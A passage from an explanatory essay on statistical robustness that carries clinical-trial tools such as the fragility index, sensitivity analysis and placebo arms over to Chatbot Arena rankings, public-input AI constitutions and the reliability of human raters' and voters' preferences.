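Missing patients may be unlikely to have reversed a result even when they outnumber the index. Suppose the large trial in the table, with its index of 9, had lost 100 patients from each arm and counted them all as having had no heart attack. If 6 of the missing placebo patients had really had heart attacks, which is about the rate among placebo patients generally, the result would lose significance only if at least 14 of the missing patients on the drug had too. That is more than twice the placebo rate. It could happen if the drug made people ill and they left for that reason, but we can't tell from the index whether it did. *On clinical trial fragility due to patients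 lost to follow up* presents a related method that addresses this more directly by including patients with unknown outcomes in the calculation.

### Trials behind cancer drug approvals

Two studies of the trials behind FDA cancer drug approvals found very different median values for the index. Del Paggio and Tannock found a median of 2 across 17 trials supporting approvals from 2014 to 2018, according to The ASCO Post's *Fragility Analysis of Phase III Trials Supporting FDA Approval of Anticancer Drugs*. *Fragility of randomized trials supporting cancer drug approvals stratified by approval pathway* (Wilson, Desnoyers and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 23 across 125 trials supporting approvals from 2010 to 2019.

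Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies treated time. Del Paggio and Tannock counted the events in each arm at the end of the trial. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients in each arm have died by then, but those on the drug lived a year longer on average. The final counts are identical, so the index is zero even though the drug worked. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by reconstructing survival times from the published graphs. They also chose the most robust trial when an approval was based on several, which would have raised their median somewhat.

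Even with the better method, 42 percent of the trials that reported how many patients withdrew or disappeared had a number higher than their index. The median index was 5.5 for trials behind accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on early evidence for serious diseases, and 25 for trials behind regular approvals. But there were only eight accelerated-approval trials, and they were smaller. As a share of the patients on the drug, the medians were almost the same (7.3 and 7.8 percent).

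It is hard to say whether 23 is a good number because, as Quatto, Ripamonti and Marasini (2025) point out in *Beyond the Fragility Index*, there is no accepted threshold above which a result counts as robust. Researchers have nevertheless calculated the index in many specialties. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reviews 84 fragility studies from orthopedics alone and reports a typical index of about 3. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* reports a median of 2.5 for drugs and 119 for vaccines. The vaccine trials were huge and the vaccines worked very well, so the difference was clear without a fragility index.

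Regulators who want a sturdier result can ask for a lower p value. Russell Katz, then head of the FDA's neurology division, said in 2012 that the agency looks for roughly p < 0.01 when a company relies on a single main trial, though this is not a fixed rule (reported in Citeline's *When Is A Single Pivotal Trial "Robust" Enough?*). A lower threshold would also exclude many of the fragile results. Among the trials that Walsh and colleagues studied, the median fragility index was 3 when p was between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 when it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 when it was below 0.001.

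### Whether the index adds anything to the p value

Those medians also suggest the main criticism of the index, which is that it mostly repeats the p value in other units. *Fragility Index* (Yang, 2019) gives two example trials, each with 500 patients per arm and 236 deaths on the standard treatment. The first has 200 deaths on the new treatment and a p value of 0.026, while the second has 180 deaths and a p value of 0.0004. Both results stop being significant when deaths on the new treatment reach 205, so the index is 5 in the first trial and 25 in the second. The trials differ only in how far their death counts are from 205, and the p value already measures that.

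The simulations in *Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022) point the same way. The page describes the index as a simple transformation of the p value, which therefore can't tell anyone more about whether a trial is valid. For large trials with equal arms, a formula from Quatto and colleagues makes the relationship explicit:

$$\text{FI} \approx (z - 1.96)\,\sqrt{x_1\left(1-\frac{x_1}{n}\right) + x_2\left(1-\frac{x_2}{n}\right)}$$

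Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the numbers of events in the two arms, $n$ is the number of patients in each arm, and $z$ is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. The value of $z$ gives the same information as the p value (p is 0.05 when $z$ is 1.96). When events are rare, the square root in the formula is close to the square root of the total number of events. For the large heart-attack trial, $z$ is 2.43 and the square root is 20.6, so the formula gives about 9.6, compared with the true index of 9.

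If two trials have the same p value, the one with more events will have the higher index, and four times as many events will roughly double it.

So the index depends on the size of the trial as well as the p value, but it is not obvious that size should count in a larger trial's favor. Walsh and colleagues think the small heart-attack trial deserves less trust than the large one. Quatto and colleagues cite statisticians who hold the opposite view, that a significant result is stronger evidence against "no effect" when it comes from a small sample. With only 100 patients per arm, a drug has to look very good to reach p = 0.02. The confidence intervals in the table are consistent with this. The small trial's data are hard to reconcile with a benefit below 14 percent, whereas the large trial's benefit could be as low as 4 percent.

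There are other good reasons to distrust small trials. For example, journals are more likely to publish the ones whose results were favorable by chance, and the index doesn't measure this bias.

Some researchers divide the index by the number of patients in the trial, which gives the fragility quotient. In 40 childhood cancer trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the median quotient was 0.026, so changing the outcomes of 2.6 percent of the patients would typically have been enough to change the verdict (*Statistical Fragility of Findings From Randomized Phase 3 Trials in Pediatric Oncology*). The quotient makes trials of different sizes easier to compare, but it can rank them differently from the index. The small heart-attack trial is more fragile than the large one by the index (1 versus 9), but less fragile by the quotient (1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, versus 9 in 8,000, or 0.11 percent).

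Quatto and colleagues list some critics who want researchers to use the index sparingly and others who want them to stop using it. Potter takes the second position in *Dismantling the Fragility Index* (2020).

Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021) defend the fragility index in *The Fragility Index Can Be Used For Sample Size Calculations*. They accept that a higher index is not conceptually different from a lower p value, but argue that doctors find patients easier to think about than probabilities, and they propose using the index to plan trials. For a trial of heart stents, the standard calculation called for about 851 patients. The investigators would have needed 987 to have roughly an even chance of an index above 10. If they had then accepted only results with an index above 10, a useless treatment would have passed about 0.3 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A sponsor could get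 the same protection by requiring a much lower p value.

### Changes that could plausibly have happened

The index also does not account for how likely the changes are. In the small heart-attack trial, it counts one of the 99 drug patients who had no heart attack as having had one, although only 1 percent of patients on the drug did.

In 2021, Baer and colleagues proposed a version that allows only sufficiently likely changes. The analyst chooses a minimum probability and rules out any change below it (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026, *Fragility measures for typical cases*). Suppose the minimum is 5 percent and she estimates the probabilities from the rates in the small trial. She can no longer add a heart attack in the drug arm, but she can remove one from the placebo arm, where 91 percent of patients had none. Removing one leaves 1 heart attack against 8, with a p value of 0.035. Removing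 two leaves 1 against 7, with a p value of 0.065. The index rises from 1 to 2, which is still low, but both changes could easily have happened.

*Hypothetical case replacement can be used to quantify the robustness* (2021) instead counts the replacements needed to reverse a result, where each replacement swaps a patient on the drug for a similar person who never took it. About 9 percent of the placebo patients in the small trial had heart attacks, so it would take about 11 replacements to produce one more heart attack. The large trial would need about 144 replacements. The small trial's result sounds much sturdier when described as "eleven patients out of 100" than as "one patient out of 100", even though the trial is the same.

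Alexander and colleagues also count how many typical people it would take to reverse a result, using an election as an example. Al Gore would have become US president in 2000 if 538 more people in Florida had turned out and voted for him. But Florida's nonvoters were only about 1.8 percent of eligible Americans. If we picked eligible Americans at random instead of choosing Florida nonvoters, we would need a group of about 30,000 before it was more likely than not to include 538 Florida nonvoters.

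### Two votes out of 57,477

The same question arises for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models and don't directly set how any model behaves, but developers use the ranking to compare and design models. They also use the statistical model that turns votes into rankings to train AI systems on human preferences.

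Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the 2023 public vote.)

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Each AI model $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

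$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A model has a 50 percent chance of beating another with the same score, a 73 percent chance if its score is 1 higher, and a 95 percent chance if its score is 3 higher. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. The Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

In this system, a vote changes scores more when its result is unexpected. If a strong model has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak one and wins, its score barely moves. If it loses, its score moves roughly 19 times as far (0.95 against 0.05).

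The dataset had 57,477 votes from an earlier period of the Arena, when versions of GPT-4 ranked highest. Huang, Shen and colleagues could not test every combination of votes, since there are about 1.65 billion possible pairs alone. Instead, they fitted the scores to all the votes, then estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models by calculating how fast the gap would change if that vote counted for slightly less. They added up the estimates for the most influential votes until the total was large enough to close the gap. Then they deleted those votes and recalculated all the scores exactly.

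Because of this last step, every reported reversal is real. But the shortcut can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a smaller set might sometimes reverse the result. The check takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

These are the numbers of deleted votes (or games) that swapped first and second place:

| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
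| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes in Chatbot Arena were both about programming. In each, one of the two leading models lost to a model ranked far below it. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated the leading model's answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, or may have wanted something that GPT-5.1 didn't account for. Either way, the Arena shouldn't delete the votes because they look odd. There are probably equally odd votes that helped the same model, so removing only the ones that hurt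 it would bias the ranking in its favor.

Deleting votes at random is much less likely to change the result than deleting chosen ones. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 attempts. In all the other datasets, the top model kept its place every time. Yet removing two particular Chatbot Arena votes is enough to change the top model, just as removing the votes of 538 particular Floridians would change the winner in the election example.

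The Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so near-equal models share a rank. Removing 29 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place, because the overlap rule has a sharp cutoff and some models fall close to it.

### Why MT-bench was harder to change

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the expert judges and careful questions may explain why its ranking held up much better.

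If someone asks for a poem or a film recommendation, two good models may both do well, and the vote then depends on taste. A hard mathematics problem has a right answer that one model may miss, but the judge has to know enough to notice. Hard questions and knowledgeable judges therefore make the better model more likely to win. This widens the gap between the scores, so it takes more votes to close it.

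The questions probably matter more than the judges, because changing the judge made much less difference than changing the benchmark. When AI models replaced the human judges, changing the winner still took 1.67 percent of the votes on MT-bench, where the judges had been experts, but only 0.018 percent on Chatbot Arena, where they had been members of the public.

But the two also compared different models. MT-bench had only six, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. The top two in Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model, released a few months apart. Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing every contest that involved the second-placed model. Changing the leader then took 38 votes instead of 2. When they also removed the models in third, fourth and fifth place, it took 63. That is still about 0.1 percent of the votes, so the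 near-tie explains much, but not all, of the fragility.

The basketball result also suggests that this sensitivity to a few data points isn't specific to AI or to careless internet voters. The basketball ranking is based on game results rather than votes, yet 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

### One vote and one principle

For a public constitution, the equivalent is the smallest number of votes that would push a statement across the cut-off. Suppose there are two opinion groups with 70 voters each, about as many as voted on an average statement in 2023, and 60 in each group agree. Using plain proportions, the group-aware consensus is

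$$\frac{60}{70} \times \frac{60}{70} \approx 0.735$$

which is above the effective cut-off of 0.723. If one person had disagreed instead of agreeing, the score would be

$$\frac{59}{70} \times \frac{60}{70} \approx 0.722$$

and the statement would be out. Its fragility index is 1.

However, the fragility index changes outcomes, whereas Huang, Shen and colleagues delete votes, and here the two give quite different answers. If we delete one agreeing vote instead of changing it, the score falls only to 59/69 × 60/70, or 0.733. It takes seven deletions to bring the statement below the cut-off. The table gives both counts for statements with more support:

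| Agree in each group of 70 | Score | Votes to change | Votes to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.735 | 1 | 7 |
| 62 | 0.784 | 5 | 27 |
| 64 | 0.836 | 9 | 42 |
| 66 | 0.889 | 13 | 53 |
| 68 | 0.944 | 16 | 63 |

The effect of deleting a vote also depends on whether it agreed or disagreed. Disagreeing votes are rare on popular statements, so each one matters more. For example, a statement with 59 and 60 agreeing votes is just below the cut-off, but deleting a single disagreeing vote raises its score to 0.733 and brings it into the constitution. Anyone who reports that "removing x votes would change the constitution" should therefore say which votes, and whether a statement would be added or removed.

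Unlike a drug trial, this example suggests a natural threshold of about eight votes, because with so few voters, chance could easily shift the number who agree by that much. Chance could therefore reverse the results for the statements in the first two rows, while those in the last three are fairly safe. But a confidence interval would have shown the same thing, much as critics of the fragility index say. The count is mainly a way to explain the interval to voters, who will understand "This principle is in by one vote."

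### When a near-tie matters

A result that depends on one or two votes can still be a good one. If two versions of GPT-4 are almost equally good, someone who picks the worse one loses almost nothing, and the company loses nothing because it made both. But if the top two models had belonged to rival companies, the same two votes might have decided which company could advertise its model as the best in the world.

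Statements in a constitution can have nearly the same score whether or not they are close in meaning. Suppose "AI should be polite" takes the last place on the list and "AI should be respectful" just misses it. Swapping them would barely change anything. But if the last place went to "AI should stay neutral on politics" and "AI should give its own opinion when asked" just missed it, swapping them could require the opposite behavior in the same conversation. Researchers have to read the statements near the cut-off to know how much a swap would matter.

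Losing one principle may barely change a model's average test score, as the similar scores of the two 2023 models suggest. If a constitution has 80 principles and training uses each equally often, one principle guides just over 1 percent of the comparisons. But the average could hide a serious problem if, for example, the lost principle was about medical emergencies, which might affect one conversation in ten thousand and matter a great deal in that one. A company that wants to know whether a borderline principle matters should test the model with and without it on prompts where it applies.

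Near-ties also matter more if someone can choose which votes to add. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Arena ranking. The 2023 participants came through a survey company, which makes this kind of attack difficult. A process that lets anyone on the internet vote is much more exposed, so its worst case is worth calculating even if random errors are harmless.

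The cheapest way to deal with a borderline statement is probably to collect more votes on it. Huang, Shen and colleagues mention a similar proposal for ranking AI models, which is to spend more of the testing budget on the models near the top. After a first round, a company could take the 20 statements closest to the cut-off and ask 1,000 new people to vote on all of them. With about 500 people in each opinion group instead of 70, the standard error of each agreement rate would fall from about 4 percentage points to 1.6. Some statements would still be too close to call, and the company could decide those by a rule it had published beforehand.

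## No true answer and no placebo arm

A drug's effect doesn't depend on whether anyone runs a trial. If the estimate hardly changes when statisticians change their assumptions, that is some evidence that it is close to the real effect. A public-input process may have no fixed value to estimate. Someone who reads "AI should be respectful" on a survey website may have had no opinion about it a minute earlier, and may have a different one tomorrow. An estimate of the public's view could therefore stay the same under every reanalysis even if the public has no settled view for it to match.

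### How settled people's answers are

Converse's classic study, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive rounds, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

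Gradual changes of mind don't explain this well. If people had been slowly changing their views, their second answers would have predicted their third answers better than their first answers did. In fact both predicted equally well. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. If a share $s$ of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss coins, the share who take the same side twice is

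$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This equals 13/20 when $s$ is 0.3, so about 30 percent of people would have had a settled opinion on a typical question. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse put the share of people with real opinions on that question below 20 percent. The other questions fitted less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

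Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, but the same wording worked well enough for people who cared about the issue. Converse found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it.

Moral choices look somewhat more stable, at least over a short period. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals almost never changed their answer. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, compared with about 40 percent for pure guessing. Misclicks don't explain this, because participants in the larger study had to confirm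 each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. People changed their answers more on the pairs they found difficult.

Other experiments change how researchers ask the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
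|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Bigger prize | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The psychologists proposed that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downward, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

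The students were not gambling with real money. To try to get rid of the effect, the researchers gave 14 students long individual instructions, reminded them of their earlier answers and let them play for cash. When these students chose the safer bet, they still priced the other one higher 56 percent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

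Even the previous question can change people's answers. In October 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to make legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. Support was 45 percent when the question came straight after one about gay marriage and 37 percent when it did not. In a vote like the one in 2023, if a different preceding statement lowered agreement in both opinion groups by 8 points, the example statement from earlier would drop from a score of 0.757 to 0.624, far below the cut-off.

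Opinions about AI seem no firmer. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of them found that opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI gives no figures, and some of the change may have come from different people answering on different days.

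The raters whose scores developers use to train models are inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had scored the same or similar material more than once. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart about one time in six. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls as 100 and a reworded version as 0.

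### Stable results from unstable people

Individual answers can be close to random while the total barely changes from one vote to the next. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement. 300 have a settled opinion, and 240 of them agree. The other 700 toss a coin, so about 350 of them agree, and the total is about 59 percent. If the company repeats the vote a month later, the total will almost certainly be within 3 points of 59, and most of the sensitivity analyses in the earlier sections will barely change it. But among the people who have an opinion, 80 percent agree.

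Random voting is less of a problem for the statements that made it into the public constitution, because each needed about 85 percent agreement in each group. Random voters agree only half the time, so they cannot make up more than 30 percent of the voters on such a statement, even if everyone else agrees with it. But people without an opinion may instead agree with anything that sounds pleasant, which would produce high agreement every time. One check is to show some participants the opposite statement. If 85 percent agree that a chatbot should always give its sources and 60 percent of a similar group agree that it should leave them out unless asked, many people are agreeing out of politeness.

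Preference reversals are harder to detect, because people reverse in the same direction each time. If one company asked people to choose between bets and another asked them to price the same bets, the two could reach opposite conclusions, and each could get the same result again if it repeated its study. OpenAI's 2025 participants also answered in two ways, by ranking whole responses and by rating criteria. Scores built from the ratings in CoVal-full matched the crowd's ranking for only 61 percent of the original pairs of responses, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Incomplete criteria probably explain part of the mismatch, but people may also weigh criteria differently when they rate them one at a time.

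Ghafouri and colleagues point out another error that repeating the ratings can't reveal. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind, each may be consistent, but the average of their scores measures neither informativeness nor kindness.

They also found that the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and that leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. This casts doubt on the assumption that random errors cancel out, but it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself.

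### What there is to be accurate about

One answer to the objection is that preferences are measurable even though nobody can observe them directly, much as psychologists measure anxiety. The estimand set out earlier for the 2023 vote makes this easier to defend. It is the share of each opinion group that would agree with a statement after a short introduction and without discussion. That share exists even if everyone in the group makes up their mind on the spot, just as a drug's effect exists even though the drug causes it. In *Collective alignment*, OpenAI takes a similar view of its proposed changes to the Model Spec, saying that getting "the ground truth" would mean going back to ask people directly about each change and its effects on the model.

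But a company can define a different estimand for every way of asking a question, and defining one doesn't show why that way is better than another. Trial sponsors face a milder version of this problem, and they can usually justify their choice by how doctors will use the drug. A similar rule seems sensible for public input. People will encounter a chatbot's principles through its replies, so a question that includes sample replies is closer to what they will experience than one that only states a principle in the abstract. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of model behavior for a similar reason.

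Drug regulators think stated preferences can be measured. ICH's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft from November 2025, covers surveys that ask patients, for example, how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. It calls for researchers to do preliminary work, fix the design and analysis in advance and document both, and it suggests registering the protocol. ISPOR's *ICH E22* says the final version should follow in 2027. The draft is in some ways a better model for public input than E9(R1) because it is about what people want. However, patients with arthritis know what pain is like and have a reason to think about side effects. If Converse was right about people who care about an issue, these patients' answers should be steadier than a random adult's opinion on how a chatbot should discuss conspiracy theories.

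So the answer works for only some statements, and a company can find out which. It could ask 200 participants to vote again on the same statements one week and two weeks later, with some of them reworded. If the first round predicts the third as well as the second round does, most of the changes are probably noise. If the second round predicts it better, people are changing their minds, and the company should repeat the whole process from time to time. Participants in OpenAI's grant program seemed to expect this, since 85 percent on average supported a clause calling for regular updates to any policy they chose.

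### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Accuracy may be the wrong standard. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that aligning AI with human values does not require finding the true moral theory. As Huang and colleagues summarize the argument, developers should use a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage to find principles that people widely regard as fair. People who dislike a principle might still accept it if they had the same chance as everyone else to influence it. Similarly, few people ask whether an election's winner matches some hidden will of the electorate, but people do care a great deal about whether officials counted the votes properly and followed the rules.

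This is the most persuasive of the answers, and it changes which trial rules matter. A team that changes the cut-off after seeing which statements it would exclude gains an unfair advantage, whether or not a true cut-off exists, so prespecification matters at least as much as in a trial. Sensitivity analysis matters for a different reason, because it shows how much power the people who made the choices had.

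Huang and colleagues say that their method is one possible approach to a fair process, since every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. That is true of the voting, but some votes counted more than others. Suppose one opinion group has 700 voters and the other has 300. One extra "agree" raises the large group's agreement rate by 1/700 and the small group's by 1/300, so a vote in the small group counts more than twice as much. The researchers chose this weighting to protect minorities, and there is a good case for it. But no statistical test can show whether it is fair, and the company should defend it openly as a political choice.

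Fairness alone is also not enough. Picking the statements by lottery would give everyone an equal chance and nobody an arbitrary advantage, but people wouldn't describe the resulting list as the public's principles. If most voters tossed coins, a vote would be close to a lottery. A fair process must still draw on what people actually think, so it needs the checks on unstable answers too.

### Stability without truth

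Robustness might be worth having even if there is no true list of public principles for the result to match. A participant whose favorite principle just missed the public constitution may be disappointed, but can see why it lost if many people in one opinion group opposed it. If it lost only because an analyst chose three groups instead of two, the participant has no such reason to accept the result. A robust result avoids this complaint because it would be the same with either number of groups.

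Some results will be unstable however well the researchers work. Hitzig and colleagues note that when people are split, any single score reflects a particular compromise, and there may be no stable target to predict. A company could then report the split or let users choose, instead of looking for a method that makes it disappear.

A bigger problem is that a process can be stable because it ignores the public. If a company always ended up with its existing constitution, whatever the public said, its process would be perfectly stable. So a good result should change when the public gives different answers, as well as stay the same when analysts make different defensible choices. To test whether the public's answers affect the result, the company has to compare its process with one in which they had no influence.

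### Two models and two constitutions

In a drug trial, the placebo arm makes that comparison possible. Public-input processes have nothing quite like it, but the 2023 project had a comparison arm, a model trained the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. This is a respectable design, since many drug trials also compare a new treatment with an existing one instead of a placebo. It estimates the effect of replacing the company's text with the public's.

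Huang and colleagues report these scores, along with those of Claude Instant 1.2, a model that Anthropic had already released:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

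The public constitution evidently did not harm the model's knowledge or math skills. Helpfulness was also about the same. Elo scores, which are based on people's choices between two models' responses, differed by a negligible 2 points.

Huang and colleagues label the scores in the last row "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in their text, where they conclude from them that people found Anthropic's version slightly more *helpful*. Anthropic's constitution did better if a high score means harmless, and the public's did better if it means harmful. Either way the difference is small, since a gap of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant, but a rough calculation from their 500 comparisons per pair of models gives about 1.7 standard errors, slightly short of the usual 1.96.

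The clearest difference was in social bias, where the public's model had lower bias scores in all nine categories. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Against Claude Instant, the public's model did better in six of the nine. The categories are not independent, so nine out of nine is weaker evidence than nine coin tosses all coming up heads, which would happen only once in 512 attempts. The test uses questions that don't contain enough information for an answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. A model that is generally more reluctant to guess could therefore improve in every category at once.

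The public's model seems to have been more reluctant to give opinions. On a test built from opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model trained on the public's principles can give answers that are less like the public's. On factual questions the pattern was reversed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers chose prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how common such differences are.

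Chance in training is the main weakness of the comparison. A training run involves many random steps, and a number called the seed determines them. Even if both models use the same seeds, the same random numbers stop having the same effects once the two constitutions lead to different choices between responses. Nobody measured how much two models trained on the *same* constitution would differ if only the seeds changed. The same problem would arise if a health program ran in only one of two villages. Testing a thousand people in each would measure the difference between the villages precisely, but would not show how much of it came from the program.

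### Rewriting with and without the public's criteria

The test of OpenAI's CoVal data came closer to a placebo. Hitzig and colleagues worried that their scores would look too good if tested on the responses people had seen while writing the criteria, so they used the two kinds of rewrite described earlier. To produce the version that followed the criteria, a model rewrote the crowd's favorite response up to three times, adding one criterion each time. It produced the general version with the same number of rewrites but without the criteria.

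The general version works very well as a placebo. Any response might improve if a model rewrites it three times, and both versions get that benefit. If people prefer the version that follows the criteria, the criteria are the reason.

However, the researchers report how often people preferred the response with the higher CoVal score across all the pairs, which was a little over 60 percent. They do not report how often the criteria version beat the general one. Suppose that the criteria version had the highest score and the original the lowest, that each rewrite beat the original 65 percent of the time, and that each rewrite beat the other half the time. The average across the three pairs would be 60 percent, even though following the public's criteria was no better than ordinary polishing. The real results may be much more favorable. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the win rate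 of the criteria version against the general one.

### A constitution from scrambled votes

A language model has no expectations and doesn't recover on its own, so it doesn't need a placebo for the usual reasons. But people who rate its responses might prefer a model because they know the public wrote its principles, so they shouldn't know which model is which.

But the votes were only one influence on the 2023 constitution. The statements themselves, the researchers' editing or the more positive wording could have lowered the bias scores, however people had voted.

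To isolate the effect of the votes, researchers could take the same 275 statements and shuffle the scores among them at random. They would then pick the top-scoring statements until they reached 95 ideas, merge and reword them in the usual way, and train a model on the result. This placebo constitution would have the same source, style and length as the real one. The only difference would be that people's votes didn't determine which statements got in.

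The difference might be small. The cut-off was just above the median score, so slightly less than half of the statements got in. If that was 130 of the 275, a random selection of 130 would include about 61 of the same statements. The two constitutions would then share nearly half their statements, and since most participants agreed with most statements, the rest might be fairly popular too. If people couldn't tell the two models apart, it would mean that the researchers could have collected the statements without holding a vote, not that the public's statements were worthless.

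One scrambled constitution might be unusually good or bad by luck. Researchers could make 19 of them and train one model on each, plus one on the real constitution, using a different seed for each model so that the calculation also accounts for chance in training. If the votes made no difference, the model trained on the real constitution would come first of the 20 only 5 percent of the time, which is the usual threshold for significance. Twenty full training runs would be expensive, but a small model would do for a first test.

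The researchers would also need a better outcome than general test scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model behaved as the public prefers. New members of the same public could compare pairs of responses, without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the one closer to how a chatbot should behave. With about 800 independent comparisons, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 55-to-45 preference for one model over the other. The researchers would still need to train several models on each side to account for differences between training runs.

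### People who took part and people who didn't

Public input may also change the people who give it. In OpenAI's grant program, two teams found that taking part in a discussion about AI policy made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. The company's summary mentions no control group, so the change may have come from participants wanting to please their hosts, or from news that made everyone more hopeful at the time.

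The standard way to deal with this in deliberative polling is to survey a control group. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. In 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. Its organizers put the same questions, before and after the event, to a control group of more than 800 people who didn't attend.

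Some of the changes were large. One proposal would have made undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States legally. Support for it among the Republicans who attended fell from 79 to 40 percent. The control group shows how much of such a change would have happened without the weekend. If support had fallen by 4 points among Republicans who stayed at home, the effect of the weekend would be 35 points instead of 39.

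A control group of this kind is more like patients who get no treatment than patients who get a placebo. It can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending a friendly weekend with strangers. A second control group could spend the same time discussing another topic. For an online vote about AI, a company could randomly invite half of its recruits to take part now and the other half a month later, and give both halves the same questionnaire in between. Random assignment matters because the grant teams found that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI. Both halves would share that optimism, so it couldn't explain a difference between them, though the result might not apply to more skeptical people.

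In CoVal, about 30 percent of the people who ranked the new responses were newcomers who had never seen the prompts or the criteria. The scores predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as the original participants' choices, which suggests that the criteria also suit people who didn't write them. OpenAI didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and the newcomers came from more countries, which if anything makes the similar results more encouraging.

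## Options that are written during the process

In most drug trials, the sponsor chooses the treatments before the first patient enrolls, and they stay the same until the end. In a public-input process, organizers, participants or language models write the options that people judge, often while the process is already running. The result can depend on which options they happened to write.

### Who wrote the statements in 2023

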